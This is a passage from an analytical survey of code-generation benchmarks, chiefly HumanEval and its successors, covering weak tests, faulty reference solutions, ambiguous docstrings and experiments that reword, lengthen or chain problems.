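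Keeping the tests that caught other models' wrong answers worked best. It exposed 16 of the 20 problems GPT-4 lost, with an average of 13.8 tests per problem. Models evidently tend to go wrong on the same inputs, so about a dozen tests aimed at those inputs catch nearly as many errors as several hundred.

People who read the answers by hand find fewer errors. In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found 19 programs among six models' answers that passed all of HumanEval's tests but were not fully correct. One was GPT-3.5's answer to problem 44, `change_base`, which rewrites a number in another base. The program divides the number repeatedly while it is greater than 0, so if it starts at 0, the loop never runs and the function returns an empty string instead of "0". None of HumanEval's tests for this problem uses 0 as the input.

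The EvalPlus tests, run on the same six models, perhaps in slightly different versions, rejected 60 answers that the old tests had accepted. Some of those rejections may be disputable, because a test can require behaviour that the docstring never mentions.

### Errors in the reference solutions

Liu and colleagues compared their rewritten reference solutions with OpenAI's and found that 18 of the originals (11%) were defective. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were slow on inputs of reasonable size.

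The worst kind of error appears in problem 124, `valid_date`. The reference solution is supposed to reject a date if its month has 30 days and its day is below 1 or above 30. The programmer left out a pair of brackets:

`if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30: return False`

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so this line in OpenAI's solution rejects every date with a day above 30, whatever the month, including 31 December 1999. None of the original tests contains a date that would have revealed the mistake.

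A faulty reference solution rarely affects a HumanEval score, since the grading program doesn't need it, but it matters when someone reuses the solutions as examples of correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which models reviewed programs labelled correct or buggy. For HumanEval, the programs labelled correct were the reference solutions. Seventeen of the 164 failed the HumanEval+ tests, and the tests could not assess another four. A model that correctly rejected one of the faulty solutions would have been marked wrong. Of the 164 deliberately buggy programs, 12 passed HumanEval's original tests.

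HumanEval+ also contains errors. Farrag took 34 programs with disputed labels from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a set of programs with one-line bugs, and checked them against their written requirements. Nineteen were defective. Of the other 15, eight had requirements that left the valid input or the right answer open, three were judged by stronger tests that expected the wrong output, and four were labelled buggy but did what their requirements asked. The reference solution to HumanEval's problem 141 had passed the stronger tests but was also defective.

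### Why audits disagree about the docstrings

The eight open cases bear on whether HumanEval's problems are as explicit as they look. According to *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), the prompts are short, averaging 231 characters, and none has a separate section for constraints or input formats.

Liu and colleagues call the task descriptions in existing benchmarks, including HumanEval, "oftentimes too vague". They mean that a docstring may not state which inputs are valid, such as only positive whole numbers, or what to do when something goes wrong. They don't count the vague docstrings. The 83 problems with contracts can't be used as that count, because a contract may only restate in code what the docstring already makes clear.

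*The Fault in our Stars* (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024) found at least one quality issue in 82% of 3,566 prompts from nine benchmarks. Two of the researchers classified the prompts independently and a third settled the differences, which took about 650 hours in total. But only 132 of the prompts came from HumanEval, and its faults are mostly of a different kind from those in the whole collection.

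| Fault | HumanEval (132 prompts) | All nine benchmarks (3,566 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Style inconsistent with other prompts | 88.6% | 8.7% |
| Badly formatted docstring | 22.0% | 51.5% |
| Spelling or grammar error | 17.4% | 8.5% |
| Function name does not match its purpose | 9.1% | 37.0% |
| Description not written as a docstring | 2.3% | 12.3% |
| Unclear description | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Wrong worked example | 1.5% | 0.4% |

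The most common fault in HumanEval is inconsistency between prompts, which hardly affects any single problem. For instance, some prompts declare their input types and others do not. Only two of the 132 prompts had an unclear description, and two had a wrong example. It is debatable whether one of those examples is wrong. The docstring of `longest` shows a blank line as the result for an empty list, but Siddiq and colleagues think it should show `None`. A live Python session prints nothing when a function returns `None`, so the blank line is what a programmer would see.

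They also corrected the faults in HumanEval, in the original Python and in a Java translation, and gave five models the old and new prompts. The results are too strange to show whether the faults matter. When they renamed functions to match what the functions do, every model scored zero on the affected problems in both languages, most likely because the tests still called the old names. StarCoder solved 3.5% of the original Python problems on the first attempt, compared with 32.2% in the EvalPlus study. With every fault corrected, GPT-3.5's score rose from 24.9% to 27.5% in Python and fell from 87.6% to 71.3% in Java.

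For *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) checked all 164 original descriptions by hand for ambiguity, inconsistency and missing information, and reported none. They did this before deliberately making the descriptions unclear for an experiment. A description had a problem if a programmer would need to ask a question before writing correct code, and the worked examples and the signature counted as part of the description. If "sort the array descendingly" became "sort the array", for instance, the examples could still show the order, so the programmer would have nothing to ask. Zero still looks slightly too low, because Farrag found two HumanEval problems with a printed example that conflicts with the benchmark's own expected result.

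Formal verification gives a stricter count of ambiguous problem descriptions. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, which restates 161 HumanEval problems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. AI agents translated each description into a formal specification and tried to prove it equivalent to CLEVER's own. For 13 problems (8%), the description allowed a valid reading that differed from CLEVER's, and no agent run produced a specification it could prove equivalent, though some runs had the worked examples and test cases. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all 13 findings.

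The true number of ambiguous descriptions is probably higher. Sosso and colleagues also found faulty formal specifications for 80 problems, which took those problems out of the comparison. These errors are in CLEVER's Lean code, not in HumanEval's docstrings.

Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) define a clear description as one that models understand. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, they had a model write many programs for the same description and ran them on the same inputs. If the programs behaved differently from one another, or contradicted the worked examples, their tool SpecFix reworded the description. It changed 23.93% of the descriptions in HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and raised pass@1 on the reworded ones by about a third. The 23.93% covers both benchmarks combined, and HumanEval's own share is probably lower because an MBPP description is often a single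 sentence.

One description asked for a program to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". In 90% of its attempts, the model DeepSeek-V3 changed the case of only the consonants, although the worked example showed that the vowels should change case too. A human reader would probably have understood this from the example. Jia and colleagues report that all of DeepSeek-V3's attempts were correct after SpecFix added the word "Additionally" between the two instructions.

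The counts differ so much because they measure different things. Wu and Fard found that a competent reader could nearly always write the intended program with the help of the examples. Liu and colleagues checked whether the text specifies the result for every possible input, and often it does not. The high figure from Siddiq and colleagues comes mainly from style and formatting problems.

HumanEval's docstrings are generally explicit about ordinary inputs but patchy about unusual ones. This mattered little when the tests used seven or eight ordinary inputs, but it matters more in HumanEval+, which uses hundreds. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), AI reviewers looked for faulty programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They missed 57, and two model raters judged that 44 of these failed on behaviour the description does not settle. The contracts exclude invalid inputs, but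 they do not specify which of two reasonable answers the reference solution gives. Part of the drop in scores from HumanEval to HumanEval+ may therefore come from wrong guesses about unstated conventions.

### What no problem or score covers

Even with better tests and clearer docstrings, HumanEval would leave out much of programming. In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) designed a standard form at Meta for documenting AI evaluations and filled one in for HumanEval. The limitations they list include that it covers only algorithmic problems in Python and does not test system design, style, documentation or security. Translations such as MultiPL-E remove only the language limitation. They also write on the form that the tests cover edge cases, which is hard to reconcile with what EvalPlus found.

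Because each function receives its data as arguments and returns a value, HumanEval does not check whether a model can read a file, handle a user's input or keep track of stored data from one call to the next. Siddiq and colleagues classify benchmarks on a six-level scale by how much surrounding code a solution depends on. HumanEval is on the second-lowest level because its functions are standalone. The higher levels involve outside packages, or code elsewhere in the same class, file or project.

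The score also leaves out most of what makes a working program good or bad. Speed counts only when a program exceeds the time limit, which affects a few problems, such as finding the *n*-th prime Fibonacci number. Liu and colleagues list that problem among the hardest for models because of its efficiency requirements. Readability does not count, so pass rates alone would not have revealed the needless complexity that Ashrafi measured in the code of some multi-agent set-ups.

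An audit can identify gaps like these, but finding out whether a high-scoring model lacks the missing skills requires testing the model on them. Yadav and colleagues attempted this with their own benchmark, also called PythonSaga, which has 185 problems spread almost evenly across their concepts. Two fifths of the problems are hard, two fifths medium and one fifth easy. GPT-4 solved 12.4% of them on the first attempt, compared with 88.4% of HumanEval in the EvalPlus study.

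GPT-4's detailed results do not fit well with the explanation that it lacked the concepts missing from HumanEval. With 20 attempts per problem, it solved 42.3% of the problems on basic concepts, 46.6% of those on intermediate concepts and 32.8% of those on advanced ones. It failed most of the basic problems, although basic concepts make up about 78% of HumanEval. No model solved any problem on basic data structures, one of the five concepts that dominate HumanEval.

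The new problems differ from HumanEval's in wording as well as concepts. Yadav and colleagues rewrote each one as an everyday situation, so a question about the longest stretch of text without a repeated character became one about car brands at a show. The wording may also have misled models. One problem, about sharing out toys, tells the program to get the number of toys from the user, but the function already receives that number as an argument. For two toys, the printed tests expect the answer "No, it is possible", while the docstring and the reference solution use "No, it is not possible", so the reference solution fails the printed tests.

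## Experiments that make the problem statement less explicit

PythonSaga set its problems in everyday situations but also required new programs, so GPT-4's low score does not show whether the model struggled with the wording or the programming. A controlled experiment would change only the description and keep the program and its tests the same. Most published experiments also change the difficulty, the format or the amount of information the model gets, which limits what they show about how well models interpret descriptions.

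### Longer instructions and contest problems in 2021

Chen and colleagues reported the earliest of these experiments in the paper that introduced HumanEval. They wrote 13 instructions for altering a string, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and paired each with a line of Python that carries it out. Joining several instructions gave a docstring, and joining the matching lines gave its reference solution. This let them make problems longer without making any single step harder. Codex's pass rate fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each added instruction. At that rate, a chain of five instructions passes between 16 and 81 times less often than a single one. This decline would be expected if Codex got each step right between a third and a half of the time, independently of the others. Chen and colleagues noted that a human programmer who can follow two such instructions in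 a row should be able to follow a chain of any length.

The docstrings grew longer but hardly vaguer, so this experiment mostly tests whether a model can keep track of explicit steps. A few of the steps are ambiguous, though. For "remove every third character from the string", the reference code removes the first character, the fourth, the seventh and so on, so it turns "abcdef" into "bcef", where most readers would expect "abde". "Remove the first and last two characters" could mean removing one character from the front or two, and "make every other character in the string uppercase" doesn't specify where to start. A model that always misread these three steps would fail any chain containing one of them. But if the steps were drawn at random from the 13, that would cut the pass rate by a factor of only about 1.3 per added step, so most of Codex's decline must have another cause.

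Codex also made mistakes with variables when a docstring mentioned several. One clear prompt told it to add 3 to `y`, subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, and return the product of `x`, `y`, `z` and `w`. Codex changed `y` and `x` but not `w`, and returned `z` times `w`.

Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on APPS, whose 5,000 test problems are divided into three difficulty levels. On the first attempt, Codex solved 4.14% of the introductory problems, 0.14% of the interview problems and 0.02% of the competition problems, compared with 28.8% of the HumanEval problems.

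APPS changes several things at once, so the gap does not establish that Codex could not work out what a contest problem required. Most APPS problems call for a complete program that reads typed input and prints its answer, unlike most of Codex's training data. Chen and colleagues tried to compensate by adding one sample input and output to each description as a hint about the format. The higher levels also need harder algorithms. Programs had to finish within three seconds, but at the introductory level, counting those that failed only because they were slow raises the score only from 4.14% to 4.33%. The sampling temperature was chosen to suit large numbers of attempts, and a lower one might have helped the first-attempt score. Contest statements are also not especially vague. Chen and colleagues described the ones they collected from contest sites for training as well written and self-contained.

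Another result suggests that many of Codex's wrong programs contradicted the problem statement. APPS problem descriptions include three worked examples. Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 programs per problem, discarded those that failed the examples, and picked one of the rest. The chosen program was correct for 22.78% of introductory problems, more than five times the rate for a single unfiltered attempt. The examples contained enough information to rule out most of the bad programs, but Codex had not used that information when writing them.

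### Retelling HumanEval problems

Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, stayed closer to HumanEval. They had GPT-4 rewrite its problems in seven ways, producing an 828-problem benchmark called EvoEval, and tested 51 models on it with one answer per problem and randomness switched off. The drops in the table are relative to each model's HumanEval score.

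| Set | Problems | What GPT-4 did | Average fall in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERBOSE | 164 | Same task, wordier description | 3.4% for instruction-tuned models |
| CONCISE | 164 | Same task, shorter description | 4.0% for instruction-tuned models |
| SUBTLE | 100 | Changed one small requirement | 5.0% |
| TOOL_USE | 100 | New task with finished helper functions | 4.9% |
| CREATIVE | 100 | New task told as a story or in an unusual way | 50.2% |
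| DIFFICULT | 100 | Added constraints or reasoning steps | 58.7% |
| COMBINE | 100 | Merged two problems into one | 78.1% |

VERBOSE and CONCISE are the cleanest tests of wording, because they leave the program and the tests unchanged. Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests, lost 3 to 4% of their score, or about five problems for a model that solves 80% of HumanEval. Base models, which have not had this training, gained 0.5% on VERBOSE and 2.1% on CONCISE. Xia and colleagues read the difference as a sign that instruction-tuned models have overfitted to HumanEval's exact sentences. They may be right, but the main result is that rewording a HumanEval problem changes a model's score very little as long as the new text keeps the information.

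On CREATIVE, the story-like set, ChatGPT scored 42.0%, down from 76.8% on HumanEval, and the 33-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek Coder scored 47.0%, down from 78.0%. But CREATIVE changes the task as well as the setting. The HumanEval problem about counting vowels became `create_alias`, a new task that also involves vowels and consonants, and the average description is more than twice as long as in HumanEval. Scores fell further on DIFFICULT, which adds requirements but no story. The models of 2024 therefore did far worse on new, longer problems with an unusual setting, but we can't tell from CREATIVE how much of the drop came from the setting.

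The stories are also less open to interpretation than their name suggests, because Xia and colleagues checked each problem for ambiguity. GPT-4 solved each new problem, added worked examples to the docstring, and then solved it again. If the two solutions gave different outputs, GPT-4 reworded the description and repeated the process. The researchers also inspected every finished problem by hand. The resulting problems were ones GPT-4 could read consistently, which may have favoured GPT-4, the model that did best on CREATIVE.

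SUBTLE tests whether a model notices a changed detail, for instance that a function should now count only lowercase vowels. Scores were on average 5.0% lower than on HumanEval, but this understates the fall because the 100 problems SUBTLE is based on are easier than the full set. Compared with those 100 originals, scores fell by 24.0%. If the other sets drew on the same easier problems, their true falls are larger too. Instruction-tuned models fell by 7.6% against all of HumanEval and base models by less than 1%, which made Xia and colleagues suspect memorised answers. But a model that recites the familiar solution and one that reads carelessly would both miss the new detail, so we can't distinguish memorisation from careless reading using these scores.

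Xia and colleagues also tested chains of instructions, this time joining whole HumanEval problems. They made 1,074 pairs by placing one docstring after another so that the second function works on the first one's result. In one pair, the program adds two numbers and then multiplies the odd digits of the sum. GPT-4 had solved both halves separately in 1,018 of the pairs, and it solved 766 of those (75.2%) when they were joined. Codex had lost far more with each added step. Joining problems can also leave the description incomplete. The digit problem expects a positive integer, but a sum can be negative, so a sensible program could fail if the tests include negative sums.

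Xia and colleagues also tried the reverse, splitting each of 50 HumanEval problems into two smaller ones. GPT-4 had solved 47 of the originals, but it solved both halves of only 37 of those. Xia and colleagues suggest that models recover solutions from training data and cannot generalise from them. The result would also fit GPT-4 solving each half independently 89% of the time, an ordinary score for it on short problems, because it would then solve both halves about 79% of the time, matching the observed rate.

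Without the helper functions in TOOL_USE, the models solved 28.6% of the problems on average. With them, their scores rose by 81.3% in relative terms. Base models gained about twice as much as instruction-tuned ones (122.0% against 60.4%), perhaps because instruction tuning mostly uses self-contained code.

### Distracting text, new rules and unstated common sense

Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) used human-written problems in *MHPP* (Mostly Hard Python Problems), whereas EvoEval used GPT-4 to write its problems. They first examined the mistakes that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder made on HumanEval and sorted the causes into seven kinds of difficulty. Twelve annotators with master's or doctoral degrees in computer science then wrote 30 new problems for each kind. The descriptions of the 210 problems average 168 words. GPT-4o solved 51.1% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with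 91.0% on HumanEval.

| Kind | What the writers had to include | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | More than 200 words, with redundant information | 52.9% | 29.6% |
| Redefinition | New concepts or rules, explained in the text | 60.1% | 39.6% |
| Commonsense | Everyday facts about time, space or shape, left unexplained | 58.8% | 35.9% |
| Cornercase | More than one boundary case that the solution must handle | 45.4% | 23.8% |
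| Complexity | More than three steps | 46.1% | 13.0% |
| Shortcut | A short solution that depends on a mathematical or logical insight | 36.3% | 27.9% |
| Codesense | More than one specific Python package | 58.2% | 37.1% |

Distraction, Redefinition and Commonsense problems depend most on reading. Both models, like GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V2.5, did better on Redefinition and Commonsense than on Cornercase, Complexity or Shortcut, which are difficult more because of the reasoning they require. Distraction was harder than Redefinition or Commonsense, but GPT-4o did better on it than on the three reasoning kinds. With 30 problems in each kind, the 95% margin of error on a score near 50% can reach 18 points, so most of the differences within a column are too small to trust. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that GPT-4o's 40-point drop from HumanEval came mainly from trouble with reading.

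MHPP has no plain versions of its problems either, so its results don't show what GPT-4o would have scored on the distraction problems without the surplus words. Its programs are longer than HumanEval's, averaging 14.9 lines, and more of them need dynamic programming, which builds an answer from the answers to smaller cases. Annotators also had to make every description clear enough for a person to turn into code without asking questions, and the commonsense problems leave out only facts that any reader could supply. The problems are therefore demanding to read but, in principle, complete.

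### Requests that are ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete

Wu and Fard created HumanEvalComm by making HumanEval's problem descriptions ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. A software engineer rewrote each problem so that a programmer would have to ask a question before writing the correct code, and a second engineer reviewed the changes. The rewriting took about 100 hours and the review another 30. Each problem has one version with each fault, 492 in all, and another 270 versions combine two faults, for a total of 762. HumanEvalComm keeps the original tests, so a correct `incr_list` must still add 1 to every element, whatever the new description implies.

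| Version of `incr_list` | Description | Worked examples | What a careful reader would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Elements "incremented by 1" | Each number goes up by 1 | Add 1 |
| Ambiguous | Elements "incremented by a number" | Each number goes up by 1 | Probably add 1 |
| Incomplete | Breaks off after "incremented" | None | Ask |
| Inconsistent | Elements "incremented by 1" | Each number goes up by 2 | Ask |
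| Inconsistent and ambiguous | Elements "incremented by a number" | Each number goes up by 2 | Probably add 2 |

Wu and Fard found ambiguity "very difficult" to create on its own. When they made a sentence vaguer, its meaning was still clear from the function signature, the worked examples or common sense. They therefore added a wrong alternative alongside the right one, so that "sort the array descendingly" became "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)". The docstring gives the task in both words and examples, so a reader can lose one and still understand the task. The finding also fits the small effect of rewording in EvoEval.

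In the table, the ambiguous `incr_list` still has its examples, so adding 1 is a correct reading of the request. The version with two faults is worse. A function that adds 2 fits both its description, which says "a number", and its examples, but the tests reject it. Wu and Fard describe these examples as conflicting with the text, though the two are consistent.

Five models received the rewritten problems: GPT-3.5 and four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The prompt allowed a model either to write code or to ask clarifying questions. If it asked, GPT-3.5 answered as the user, with access to the original description, and the model then wrote its code. More than 60% of the responses were code. GPT-3.5, CodeLlama and CodeQwen asked questions less than 20% of the time, and DeepSeek Chat asked most often, at 37.93%. For most of the models, pass@1 fell by 35 to 52% relative to the original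 problems. Incomplete descriptions led to the most questions but also the lowest pass rates.

The fall in pass@1 is weak evidence of the models' skill at interpretation, because anyone who writes code from an incomplete description, model or person, has to guess. The low rate of questions is stronger evidence, but this measure counts every reply that contains code as a failure, even when the model correctly inferred the missing requirement from the examples. The simulated user was also unreliable. Wu and Fard found that it praised questions the model had never asked and sometimes gave answers that did not restore the missing requirement.

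How often a model asks clarifying questions seems to depend partly on the procedure. Wu and Fard built a three-step agent on GPT-3.5 that wrote code, looked for questions raised by the description and its own code, and then rewrote the code using the answers. Its rate of asking questions was 58 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3.5 alone, but its pass@1 was only 8 points higher. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and larger or later ones may ask more readily.

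### Short tickets that leave out the edge cases

Real requests rarely contradict themselves the way HumanEvalComm's do, and more often describe only the ordinary case. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (July 2026) tested much newer models on requests of that kind, which they call tickets after the short work requests that software teams exchange. One ticket describes a function that expands a range such as "3-6" into a list of whole numbers and turns a single number into a list of one. It doesn't specify how to handle an empty string, a reversed range or "1-2-3". The models saw only the ticket, but hidden, handwritten tests checked their functions against a fuller list of rules.

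Haeri and Ghelichi also gave the same five models 24 problems spread evenly through HumanEval+, and asked for three answers to each.

| Model | First answers with a bug, HumanEval+ sample | First answers with a bug, short tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3% | 46% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 8% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3% | 67% |

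Over all five models, 6% of the HumanEval+ answers had a bug. The ticket figures cover eight tasks for the Claude models and twelve for the other two. Every Claude answer on the four extra tasks had a bug. Haeri and Ghelichi also wrote eight tasks that had difficult algorithms but tickets that fully described the behaviour, and they found no bugs in 45 answers. They asked for quick answers without extended reasoning and switched off Gemini's thinking mode, so models that take longer might do better on the tickets.

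The percentages depend heavily on which tickets Haeri and Ghelichi wrote, and a different set could have given almost any figure. Haiku and Sonnet each answered the eight main tickets three times. Five tickets produced a bug in all six answers, and three never did. A figure of 62% therefore means that five of the eight tickets left out a rule that these models do not follow by default.

Some of the rules are also debatable. For `clamp`, which forces a number into a range, the models wrote the standard one-line solution, `max(lo, min(x, hi))`. When the lower limit is above the upper one, this line returns the lower limit, but the hidden tests expect an error. Many programmers would write the same line and consider it finished. Opus's range function already stops with an error on "1-2-3", but Haeri and Ghelichi list this as a gap because the message comes from Python's number conversion and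 does not mention a malformed range.

Haeri and Ghelichi wrote six more tickets to address the possible objection that they had invented the edge cases and then marked the models down for not guessing them. The edge cases in these tickets follow published standards or common library conventions, including the internet standard for four-part network addresses, the CSS grammar for colour codes and the checksum for ten-digit ISBNs. Three models gave 34 usable answers, and 29 of them (85%) had a bug. The rules the models missed include how to treat an address with leading zeros and how to handle a run of capitals, as in "HTTPServer", when converting a name to lowercase words joined by underscores.

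Another experiment used existing software to check the models' code. It described eight functions from Python's standard library in short tickets, under neutral names, and compared the models' functions with the real ones. Of 32 answers, 15 (47%) were wrong. In an earlier version, the tickets named the library functions, and the models reproduced them almost perfectly. Of all the experiments on loose requests, this comes closest to changing the description alone, because the target functions and the check stay the same and only the names differ. A name lets the model recall the function as well as understand the request, but a programmer would use it the same way. On functions from two machine-learning libraries, 10 of 28 answers had a bug, and on four version-number functions from Python's packaging tools, 14 of 16 did.

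These results answer the charge that the rules were made up, but they don't show whether a competent person would have followed them. For example, one of the packaging functions returns a malformed version string unchanged, where a careful programmer might well have raised an error. Haeri and Ghelichi did not give the tickets to people, so there is no human rate to compare with the models'.

Other parts of the study suggest that the models failed mostly because they lacked information. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote tests for the first answers and then repaired the code that failed them. After repair, 60% of the answers to the eight main tickets were correct when the test writer had only the ticket and an instruction to try invalid inputs and edge cases, and all of them were correct when it also had the list of rules. The list format hardly mattered, since the test writer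 still caught 27 of the 30 buggy answers when the same rules were in one paragraph. It caught two when it had no rules but was told to break the task into separate behaviours.

Haeri and Ghelichi also prompted Sonnet to infer the missing rules from the ticket. With a plain prompt, it mostly restated the ticket, and tests based on its rules caught 47% of the bugs. When the prompt told it to put error and boundary conditions first, the tests caught every bug but also rejected a third of the correct programs. One of its rules, for instance, required a function for reading Roman numerals to refuse lowercase letters, which the hidden rules allow. Sonnet could find the gaps in a ticket but could not tell how the author would want them filled. The ticket doesn't contain that information, so a benchmark that doesn't let the model ask questions can only measure how often its guesses match the author's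 intent.

### Two meanings of "scenario"

Story-like problems such as CREATIVE's put the task inside a scenario, meaning a situation from which the reader has to work out what to program. *ScenEval* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) instead takes the word from software testing, where a scenario is a situation in which people use a system. For a language model, this becomes a category of requests. The benchmark has 12,864 Java tasks, each labelled with its source, topic and complexity, so a researcher can score a model only on, say, questions about multi-threading from an online forum. A ScenEval result "by scenario" is a score broken down by type of use, which doesn't mean that the model had to interpret a story.

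One of these breakdowns does relate to loose requests. About 10,500 of the tasks are questions posted on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and Paul and colleagues did not edit the questions' text. The rest are exercises from textbooks and a tutorial website. ChatGPT solved 75.64% of the exercises and 67.07% of the forum questions on the first attempt.

Benchmark descriptions are explicit partly because people edit them to be. In *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024) reviewed 14 benchmarks and found that people had edited the tasks by hand in all but one, the translated set MultiPL-E. One purpose of this editing is to remove ambiguity and fill in missing details. CoderEval, a set of functions from GitHub projects, employed 13 people for this work.

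The gap of 8.6 points between exercises and forum questions is hard to attribute to wording, however. Paul and colleagues used a tool to generate tests from both the reference solution and ChatGPT's program, and counted an answer as correct only if both programs passed all the tests. For the forum questions, the reference solution was an untested forum answer. If it was wrong or did less than the question required, a correct program from ChatGPT would fail. ChatGPT's scores also fell as the programs became more complex, whatever the topic, and forum questions may need more complex programs than exercises do. The forum questions are also not a fair sample of what people type in a hurry, because Stack Overflow's users close the ones they find unclear.

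## Experiments that require several functions or a class

Because a HumanEval answer is always one function, several research groups have built tests that require two linked functions or a whole class, but no surrounding project. Models score lower on these tests than on HumanEval. A lower score does not by itself show that models struggle to connect the parts, because a program with more parts has more places where an error can occur.

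### A second problem that builds on the first

*HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced *self-invoking tasks*, in which a model solves one problem and then must call its own solution to solve a harder one. HumanEval Pro extends each of the 164 HumanEval problems in this way.

The open model DeepSeek-V2.5 drafted the extensions. Its prompt contained a HumanEval problem with its solution and asked for a more complex problem that requires several calls to the old function, along with a new solution and test inputs. The researchers got the expected outputs by running the drafted solutions on the test inputs rather than asking a model to predict them, because even GPT-4 predicts a program's output correctly only 63.4% of the time. They corrected faulty solutions by hand and ran them again. In the first round 64.0% of the solutions worked, in the second 98.8%, and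 in the third all of them.

Problem 14, `all_prefixes`, asks for every prefix of a string from shortest to longest, so "abc" gives `['a', 'ab', 'abc']`. The extension, `all_prefixes_for_list`, takes a list of strings and returns the prefixes of each. With the first function written, the second needs only one line, `return [all_prefixes(s) for s in strings]`. The model receives both descriptions together, with a note that the second solution requires calls to the first, and writes both functions in one file. The printed tests check only the second function's output, so a model that solved the extension without using its first function would also pass.

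### Scores on HumanEval Pro

Yu and colleagues tested more than twenty models. The table shows eight of their pass@1 results, with HumanEval+ for comparison. The prompt for the last column also included an example.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | HumanEval Pro | HumanEval Pro with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.6% | 90.2% | 76.2% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, instruction-tuned | 92.7% | 87.2% | 70.1% | 80.5% |
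| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1% | 86.0% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.2% | 84.8% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 86.0% | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 90.2% | 83.5% | 73.8% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.2% | 86.6% | 72.0% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, base | 65.9% | 60.4% | 61.6% | 67.1% |

The abstract gives o1-mini's HumanEval score as 96.2%, so its loss is either 20 or 21 points. Yu and colleagues put the usual loss at 10 to 15 points, but 13 of the 24 models in their main results lose more than 20 points relative to HumanEval. The 10-to-15 range better fits losses relative to HumanEval+, which are 14 points for o1-mini and 11 for GPT-4o.

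Four models tie at 90.2% on HumanEval but score from 72.0% to 77.4% on HumanEval Pro, a gap of nine problems between the highest and lowest. By McNemar's test, that gap would be significant only if there were at most 21 problems that one of those two models solved and the other didn't. HumanEval Pro may rank these four models better than HumanEval does, but a gap this small is weak evidence of that.

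Instruction tuning helped much less on HumanEval Pro than on HumanEval. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score by 26.8 points on HumanEval and by 8.5 on HumanEval Pro. The 1.5-billion-parameter version also gained 26.8 points on HumanEval but lost 3.7 on HumanEval Pro. Yu and colleagues conclude that current instruction tuning does little for self-invoking tasks.

The base model's scores make that conclusion less certain. Every HumanEval Pro problem contains a HumanEval problem, so the Pro version should be harder. Yet with an example in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved 67.1% of HumanEval Pro and 65.9% of HumanEval. Its HumanEval score probably understates its ability, which would exaggerate the gain from instruction tuning. Yu and colleagues took HumanEval scores from published results where they could, so the two scores may not have been measured the same way.

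### Why the drop is hard to interpret

A HumanEval Pro answer normally needs two correct functions, so scores would fall even if models had no trouble connecting them. A model that solves 90.2% of single problems would get two equally hard problems right about 81% of the time. The four tied models scored 72.0% to 77.4%, which is what they would get if they solved the second problem 80% to 86% of the time after writing a correct first function. Those rates are close to their HumanEval+ scores of 83.5% to 86.6%, and DeepSeek-V2.5 had instructions to make the second problem more complex. A somewhat harder second problem could therefore account for the whole drop.

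A controlled test would give the models a correct first function, ask them to solve the second problem, and compare that score with the self-invoking one. Yu and colleagues did not run this test. Xia and colleagues came closer with EvoEval's joined problems, since they counted only pairs whose halves GPT-4 had solved separately, but joining the problems left some descriptions incomplete.

Yu and colleagues sorted the problems by whether a model passed the original and the extended version. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B failed about 30% of the extended problems, and on more than a quarter of all problems it passed the original but failed the extension. Few of its failures can therefore come from HumanEval problems it could not solve. The sorting does not separate failures caused by a hard second problem from failures caused by using the first function badly, because both count as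 a pass followed by a failure.

The error messages don't separate them either. Of o1-mini's 39 failures on HumanEval Pro, 27 were wrong outputs and eight were name errors, which occur when a program uses an undefined name. GPT-4o had 28 wrong outputs and 11 name errors. A wrong output could come from misusing the first function or from an ordinary mistake in the second. A name error could come from calling a function the model never wrote, which would look like a connection failure, or from giving a function the wrong name. In the example that Yu and colleagues printed, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved the prefix problem and called its first function correctly, but it named the second one `all_prefixes_of_strings`, while the tests called `all_prefixes_for_list`.

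None of the other three HumanEval Pro failures they printed comes from a wrong call to the first function:

- **Problem 153.** o1-mini wrote its second function for a list of pairs, and the tests passed it a dictionary. The call to the first function was correct.
- **Problem 24.** The first function finds the largest divisor of a number that is smaller than the number itself. The second must find the largest divisor that several numbers share, for which the first is hardly any use. The 7-billion base version of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote a separate search and wrongly excluded the smallest number in the list, so it returned 5 where the answer was 15. A function that simply returned the smallest number in the list would pass every printed test.
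- **Problem 73.** The first function counts how many numbers in a list must change for it to read the same in both directions, and the second does this for every row and column of a grid. GPT-4o's program crashed on a test whose "grid" has rows of eight, seven and five numbers.

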